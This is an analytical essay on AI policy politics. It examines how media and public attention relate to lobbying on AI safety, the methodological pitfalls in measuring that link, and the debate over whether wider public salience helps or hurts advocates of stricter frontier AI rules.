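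If journalists react to a release within days and lobbyists within two months, attention will always rise before participation. The estimate of c would then be above zero even if no lobbyist read the coverage. Economists have had this problem before. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Kilian and Lütkepohl on early tests that seemed to show changes in the money supply lead changes in income. The result weakened once researchers added other variables. Omitting a third variable can create a false link or hide a real one.

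Adding model releases and hearings to the equations would help show whether attention itself draws organisations into the debate. Comparing issues would help more, because a release that raises interest in all of AI can't explain why safety groups joined and copyright groups didn't. Chance differences in news coverage could provide an even better test. A warning about AI published on the day a war breaks out gets less coverage than a similar warning in a quiet week. If fewer organisations joined the debate after warnings that other news crowded out, the lack of coverage would be the likely reason.

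An experiment could test whether campaigning increases public attention. A campaign group that planned to advertise in 40 districts could start in 20 chosen at random, then compare local news coverage and searches in the two sets before advertising in the rest. Choosing at random would prevent the group from favouring districts where interest was already growing.

The volume of debate and its content can also change separately. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Goldmann and Plümer, who found that the stories the Parliament told about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. They still mostly expressed confidence in AI's potential and in governments' ability to manage it. A count of speeches would show a surge of attention after ChatGPT, but it would not show that politicians had adopted the concerns of AI safety groups.

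### When the order of events misleads

Organisations often act before events they expect. Suppose a committee announces in April that it will vote on a safety bill in June. Trade associations hire lobbyists in May, and newspapers cover the vote in June. Participation rises before attention, so the model's estimate of g would be positive, even though the committee's timetable caused both. The dataset should therefore record when officials announce hearings and votes, as well as when they take place.

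Quarterly reports cause a different problem, because researchers often have to guess whether the news or the response came first. If organisations respond to a burst of news after six weeks, and the news is equally likely to come at any point in a 13-week quarter, about 54% of the responses (7 ÷ 13) will fall in the same quarter as the news and look simultaneous with it.

The model also treats b, c, f and g as constant. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that Granger tests depend on this. This assumption is doubtful for AI politics, which had no large super PACs before August 2025. Estimating the links separately before and after that date would be more realistic but would leave fewer months for each estimate.

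### Participation that the records miss or count twice

Many people who do political work for companies don't appear in lobbying reports. Among them are policy staff, who study regulation, write position papers and advise executives but usually don't speak to American officials themselves. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) used LinkedIn job titles to identify these staff and estimated, very roughly, that policy teams are 13 times the size of lobbying teams. The gap is smaller in their firm-level averages. The average firm in their data has 1.5 policy staff and 0.68 lobbyists, and the average Fortune 100 firm has 52 and 18.

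Hall and Sun found that firms with more lobbyists tend to have more policy staff, and that the two usually grow together. But policy teams have grown faster over the past two decades, so lobbying reports probably capture a shrinking share of corporate participation and understate its long-term growth.

Delays in registration create a more serious bias. A small safety group might spend a year writing articles and briefing journalists before it does enough lobbying to register. The records would then make it look as if media attention had drawn the group into politics, when the group had helped create that attention.

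Newspaper opinion articles can also count as both attention and participation. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Mixed groups from companies and universities wrote the other four. If a researcher counted a campaign group's article as both attention and participation, the two measures would rise together by definition. The simplest remedy is to leave opinion articles out of the media count.

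### Can a machine read what organisations want?

A dataset of this size would probably need AI to sort the documents, though an AI classifier can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (poltextLAB, 2026) describes a review of more than fifty years of agenda-setting research, in which Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők highlight automated classification as one of the field's advances.

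*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested this with responses to the European Commission's consultation on the AI Act. In 348 cases, the same respondent had both written a text and answered survey questions about their own concerns. A language model scored each text five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, rights and the need for explanations of AI decisions. Agreement between the five sets of scores was above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement.

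The model's scores barely correlated with the survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explanations and 0.18 for rights, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is partly because they measured different things. The model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. These can differ because an organisation can discuss a risk at length to argue that it is small.

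The gap also differed by type of respondent. Relative to other respondents, business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities sounded less worried. Business associations may write in a different style. Companies may also emphasise risk in public to appear responsible, but that would not easily explain the gap, because both the texts and the survey answers came from the Commission's public portal.

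In a study of attention and participation, the worst errors would be those that vary with news coverage. Suppose business groups start mentioning catastrophic risk because it is in the headlines, but ask for the same policies as before. A program that looked for safety language would count them as new participants in AI safety, and c would appear to be above zero although nobody had joined. To catch this, researchers would need people to check a sample from every year and type of organisation, especially from months with heavy coverage. They should also record what an organisation talks about separately from what it asks the government to do.

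### The link from attention to participation

The evidence that attention increases participation depends heavily on whose attention is involved, and it is strongest for government attention. Leech and colleagues argue that a lobbying community seldom grows beyond a select few unless officials act on the issue. The small effect of hearings on lobbying and the growing opposition to SB 1047 as it neared passage both fit this view.

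In the European Union, consultations in areas the public cared about attracted more organisations, which is some evidence that public attention increases participation. In the United States, public attention explains little of the growth in AI lobbying so far, because lobbying grew while AI's rank among voters' issues stayed the same.

News coverage is the hardest kind of attention to interpret, because it rose at about the same time as both government activity and lobbying in 2023. If the estimated link between coverage and lobbying (c) fell to near zero once the model included hearings, coverage might still bring organisations in by prompting hearings, or hearings might cause both the coverage and the lobbying. Only the first would be a real effect of attention. Telling the two apart would take daily records or an unrelated news event that happened to change how much coverage AI received.

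The warnings of September 2026 offer a better test than 2023 because they were specifically about catastrophic risk. If attention leads organisations to participate, new registrations to lobby on frontier safety should rise faster in the following months than those for copyright or data centres. The comparison would still need to allow for November's elections, which gave many organisations a reason to approach the new Congress about AI.

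### The link from participation to attention

Organisations can clearly draw attention to a particular decision. Mass comment campaigns do this for agency rules that almost nobody would otherwise notice, and the technology industry's opposition helped make SB 1047 national news. There is much less evidence that organisations can make AI more important to voters, and nobody measured this effect even in the Bores primary.

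The largest recent jump in public attention to AI followed one researcher's resignation. In the model, a resignation is an outside event, not participation by an organisation. Groups such as the Center for AI Safety may have helped spread the story, but their contribution would be hard to separate from the story's own appeal.

The brief peak in searches for "AI extinction" in May 2023 is a clearer case, because it coincided with a statement from the Center for AI Safety. This suggests g can be above zero for a short time. Interest then faded, even though many more organisations were lobbying on AI by the end of that year. Most of them weren't working on extinction, and lobbying often happens out of public view, so this is evidence against a strong loop but doesn't rule out a weak one.

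If attention and participation reinforced each other, attention would stay higher long after the event that raised it. With the invented numbers from earlier, a single burst of 10 units of attention would fade to 0.16 after six months if participation had no effect on attention. With the reinforcing loop, it would still be at 0.84, about five times as high, because the organisations that joined would keep the subject in the news. Six months after the warnings of September 2026 is March 2027.

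## Does wider attention help those who want stricter AI rules?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether more public attention would help them. Some want the largest audience they can get, because AI companies have more lobbyists and better access to officials. Others would rather settle the details with companies and legislators before most voters take an interest, because they fear a public argument would produce rules that do little about severe harm.

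### The case for a bigger audience

A side that is losing an argument in private has good reason to make it public. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider built a theory of politics on this point. He wrote in 1960 that "it is the weak who want to socialize conflict", meaning to draw more people into it. He had already argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that fairly small changes in how visible a conflict is, and how many people it involves, can change who wins.

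In this theory, the weak side is whichever side is losing at the time, which isn't always the poorer one. Schattschneider's examples include opponents of public housing who pressed for local referendums on housing projects. In AI policy, after California's SB 1047 passed the state Senate almost unanimously, its business opponents brought in startup founders, academics and members of Congress, and the governor vetoed it. After the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws, Republican governors and hundreds of state legislators joined its opponents, and the Senate removed it. Widening the conflict seems to have helped the losing side both times, but only the second result pleased people who want stricter rules.

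Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less power companies have over the rules. Private meetings and technical knowledge matter a lot when few people are watching, but a politician who gives companies what they want may lose votes when many are.

Companies don't always lose when politics attracts more public attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, reviewed research from a decade of rising populism and judged that lobbying that draws little public attention was still "alive and well". Companies could therefore lobby quietly over the wording of a frontier safety law during a noisy dispute over data centres.

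Campaigners may not need the public to care about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test favoured messages about jobs and children, think that worry about these subjects can create "policy demand" for AI safety rules. In their account, groups with different complaints would press for action, and legislators would respond with laws that reach beyond the original complaint. After a teenager's suicide involving a chatbot, for example, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could also help prevent severe harm. The researchers compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of a single environmental agenda, but they present the comparison as a way of thinking about the issue, not a prediction.

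The last step is the doubtful one. A law that requires companies to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't require them to test whether a model can help build a weapon, and auditors who can judge self-harm risks may know nothing about weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the process could stall at age limits or parental controls, or lead the industry to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. Their experiment measured which messages people found compelling, so it provides no evidence about what laws would follow.

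### The case for caution

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that high salience makes AI policy volatile and disconnects it from what AI is actually doing, because AI's effects are diffuse and hard to trace. Voters will know that AI is important without knowing what it has caused, so once AI job losses become a big political subject, people will blame AI for unemployment from any source. Some of the worst risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, may have no visible effects until something goes badly wrong.

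When AI draws wider attention, politicians attach it to causes they already had. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporate power, has become an advocate of pausing AI development, while Senator Josh Hawley has extended his criticism of large technology companies to AI developers. Their success depends on the economy and the national mood, which AI policy specialists can't control. The new allies may also disagree with the specialists about the technology. Leicht notes that many of AI's mainstream critics think it is a scam, and people who think AI barely works have little reason to support rules to stop it from escaping control.

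More public attention therefore widens the range of possible outcomes, for better or worse. Leicht thinks the risk is worth taking for policies that could never pass quietly, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses. Attention also works well for blocking policies, because opponents only have to agree on what they oppose. Opponents of the moratorium ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear human extinction.

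He thinks it is a bad bet for frontier safety, where a rule that is only roughly right could be worse than none. A heavy-handed law might lead developers to keep their most powerful models for internal use, where the public would have less influence over them. He cites a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a gamble that went wrong. AI safety advocates had helped to interest the two in the subject, but he considers their bill badly designed and almost certain to fail.

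Schattschneider's theory supports part of this. He thought the greatest danger to any cause was a bigger, irrelevant conflict that drew away public attention, rather than a direct attack by its opponents. A campaign for safety rules for frontier AI might lose its audience to an argument about electricity bills, even if nobody rebuts its arguments.

Legislators in most states introduced bills on chatbots in 2026, while only three states have frontier safety laws, and November's local ballot measures on AI were about data centres. These may be signs that other AI issues are displacing frontier safety, but they don't show that this has happened. Illinois passed its frontier safety law when opposition to data centres was already intense.

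Leicht supports his argument with examples, not measurements, and the largest recent change in AI's importance to voters fits it only partly. That importance jumped within a week in September 2026, so it is volatile. But the jump followed a researcher's warning about extinction, so news about AI safety itself can move the public. If Leicht is right, most later changes should follow prices, unemployment and the president's popularity more closely than they follow events in AI.

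### How each side answers the other

An obvious objection to keeping an issue quiet is that it shuts the public out, and Leicht admits that this worries him. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to look for a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the result. This is reasonable if he only means that advocates shouldn't hurry to start a public fight. His further suggestion that both sides could use political spending to steer politicians away from the subject is harder to accept, because voters can't judge politicians' records on an issue that nobody mentioned.

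Campaigners also object that companies have no reason to compromise in private unless they fear that a public fight would go worse for them. Leicht partly agrees. He warns the industry that refusing every compromise will push moderate advocates into alliances with populists, and he would use the prospect of populist anger to get a deal before that anger arrives. But the threat works only if companies believe it, which is easier if the public has already been angry once.

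California's SB 53 offers evidence for both sides. It passed with Anthropic's endorsement and few registered opponents, which looks like the quiet compromise that Leicht recommends. But it followed the very public fight over SB 1047, and companies knew that a stricter bill had nearly become law. If SB 1047 had drawn as little attention, SB 53 might never have passed.

Advocates of wider attention can answer the charge of imprecision by arguing that someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is very high may prefer an unreliable route to strict rules over a reliable route to mild ones. Leicht acknowledges this. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, and studies of lobbying can't settle that question.

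### More lobbyists or more voters?

A conflict can widen because more organisations take part or because more of the public pays attention. In *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka argue that researchers often confuse the two. Using randomly chosen EU issues and records of contacts with European Commission officials, they found that business dominated more as the number of organisations rose, and less as public attention rose.

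Their explanation is that many more business groups are available to join. Suppose ten business groups and eight citizen groups are working on a proposal, and another 800 business groups and 200 citizen groups could join them. If a tenth of each pool joins, there will be 90 business groups and 28 citizen groups. Business's share rises from 56% to 76%, even though citizen groups are just as likely to join. *More business as usual?* (2019) compared 70 EU issues and found that salience and the number of groups explained the presence of business lobbyists better than where the lobbying took place (the Parliament, the Commission or the media).

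In *Who leads the band?*, Berkhout and Hanegraaff used a vector autoregression to study which kinds of interest group tended to follow others into meetings with EU commissioners and senior aides from 2014 to 2024. Meetings with business groups led to more meetings with business groups. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sometimes followed other groups but hardly ever went first. Berkhout and Hanegraaff conclude that lobbying bandwagons in Brussels, in which some groups' lobbying prompts others to join, mainly draw in other well-organised insiders and seldom set off the public attention that might bring in challengers.

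But NGOs have few chances to go first. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) reports that only 16% of the Commission's lobbying meetings since the start of its current term involved NGOs, and that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access represented corporate interests. A commissioner or an official also has to agree to a meeting, so a run of business meetings might reflect the Commission's own invitations. And counts of meetings leave out protests, petitions and press campaigns, which are the most likely ways for an outsider to go first.

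SB 1047 resembles the European pattern, since nearly all those who joined the debate late were opponents. For campaigners, the lesson of the European work is to seek attention from voters, not just more lobbyists. They may be unable to attract voters without also attracting lobbyists, because companies have a reason to call in their trade associations when an issue becomes prominent enough to frighten them.

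### Does attention divide the parties?

Attention could also make AI a partisan issue, which would make it harder to pass laws wherever neither party can act alone. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how such divisions begin in American state politics. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. The table gives some of the answers.

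| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

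Legislators from both parties thought AI was a problem, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating it immediately. The parties differed more over what to do. The agreement is less certain than the disagreement because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A survey that small could easily have missed a real 15-point gap between the parties, but the gaps over regulation, policing and weapons are probably too wide to be due to chance.

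Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. They trace these through four cases.

- **Idaho, 2019.** A bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that there was any racial bias, the sponsor turned to transparency. The final bill only gave the public access to information about the software, and it passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was central to drafting it.
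- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. When a later amendment made some employers report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- **Colorado, 2021.** Insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in AI-assisted insurance pricing, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.
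- **Colorado, 2022.** A bill pausing purchases of facial recognition by police and schools had the support of six academic witnesses. Only two witnesses opposed it, both from the security technology industry, and some Republicans voted for it.

The Colorado sponsors combined policing, which divides the parties, with schools, which helped avoid a party-line fight. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", attaching a new issue to whichever existing policy area offers the best chance of success. Sponsors of AI bills could choose because AI didn't yet belong to any one area. The researchers think this freedom is shrinking as lobbying becomes better coordinated and legislators move from mild measures to stricter ones.

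None of the four cases was about frontier AI, and all predate ChatGPT. The study also didn't measure public attention, so it can't show that attention divides the parties. It does suggest that a campaign tying AI to race or the size of government would be more likely to lose Republican support than one about secrecy or children.

By 2026 opinion on AI still did not divide fully along party lines. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* cites an NBC News poll from February and March in which 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI well, 19% chose Democrats and 33% said neither party would. Politicians in both parties described a race with China, which Republicans used to argue for fewer rules and faster construction, and Democrats to argue for stricter limits on chip exports. Rising energy bills had turned voters of both parties against data centres.

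A bill can become law even when the parties are divided over it, as Colorado's insurance bill shows. In a state where one party holds the legislature and the governorship, campaigners might get more from a public fight that pleases that party than from a quiet deal with both. They still need Republican support in Congress, where a bill needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

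### Four outcomes that people confuse

An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law, and a law can pass but require little or go unenforced. Attention might help at one of these stages and hurt at another, though both sides tend to speak of "winning". The table lists the evidence that would count against each side.

| Outcome | Evidence against seeking attention | Evidence against avoiding it |
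|---|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Worry about AI safety rises, but new hearings and bills are about other AI subjects | Hearings and bills on frontier safety increase more than those on other AI subjects after public warnings |
| Passing a law | Bills with similar duties pass more often when few voters are watching | They pass more often when many are |
| The law's content | Well-publicised bills lose their safety duties or never had any | Well-publicised bills keep testing and audits that quiet ones lose |
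| Enforcement | Regulators act no more often when the public is watching | Regulators ignore violations until the public notices them |

The evidence that attention helps is strongest for agenda-setting. In *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Stevens studied 56 EU issues using 185 interviews with officials and lobbyists and 818 media articles. Citizen groups had more influence than business over what reached the agenda and what stayed off it, but only when they attracted media attention. Stevens argues that citizen groups can tell officials what the public wants, and that this matters more at this stage than technical expertise.

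Hanegraaff measured whether a group got the result it wanted and whether it thought itself influential. Getting the result could be partly luck, and a group may overestimate its influence. He also told ACES (2021), a research centre at the University of Amsterdam, that companies are the first to consult the Commission on new issues. The two findings are compatible, since a company can reach the Commission first and still fail to keep an unwelcome subject off the agenda. In the United States, one advocate said that more members of Congress wanted to hear about extinction risk after the warnings of September 2026, but it is too early to say whether hearings or bills will follow.

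In the United States, wider attention appears to have helped more with stopping AI laws than with passing them. Opponents stopped SB 1047 and the moratorium after very public fights, while SB 53 became law after a less public one. These are only three cases, and SB 53 also required much less of companies, so it might have passed with any amount of publicity. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, an advantage that advocates of strict rules had when they opposed the moratorium but lack when they propose laws of their own.

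**The law's content.** The best measurements come from Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, who studied 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. Commission officials placed the groups involved, the final law and the result of having no law on a scale from 0 to 100. A group's success was

(its distance from the result of having no law) − (its distance from the final law)

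Manufacturers wanted no change to noise limits for car tyres (0), which is also what would have happened without a law. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100), and the law ended up at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75. The table shows the average scores.

| | Little conflict between groups | Much conflict between groups |
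|---|---|---|
| Business | 9.6 | −8.7 |
| Citizen groups | 15.8 | 28.1 |

Business did better when the groups' positions were close together, and citizen groups did better when the positions were far apart. Business averaged 7.7 on the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, compared with −1.8 over all issues, so opposition probably matters.

Conflict between lobbyists is different from public attention. Dür and colleagues found no link between the number of newspaper reports and groups' success, but they estimated one effect for all groups together. That estimate would be close to zero if attention helped citizen groups and hurt business by the same amount, so their finding doesn't contradict Culpepper.

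These results may also not apply well to the United States. The Commission mostly proposes laws that are likely to pass, and 108 of the 125 it proposed in 2008 had passed by the time of the study. A company that opposes regulation starts from a much worse position there than in Congress. California's SB 1047 became weaker during the summer when the argument over it was loudest, which is evidence against seeking attention. But Idaho lawmakers reached agreement by dropping the strictest part of their bill, so quiet compromise can weaken a bill too.

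Very little evidence exists on the enforcement of AI safety laws. Colorado's insurance law required companies to test their systems and report on them but had no enforcement, according to Jacobson and colleagues, and neither did the amendment in Illinois. Some apparent agreement between the parties may therefore last only as long as the laws are not enforced. Republican legislators in the survey were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own expertise in AI, without which a regulator would have to rely on what companies tell it.

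Fewer people are usually watching when a law is enforced, and under Culpepper's theory, companies should do best in those conditions. Dür and colleagues cite American research that found business dominated the writing of agency rules. A public campaign could help by making a regulator afraid to ignore a violation, but it would have to last for years after the law passed. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audits have yet to take effect.
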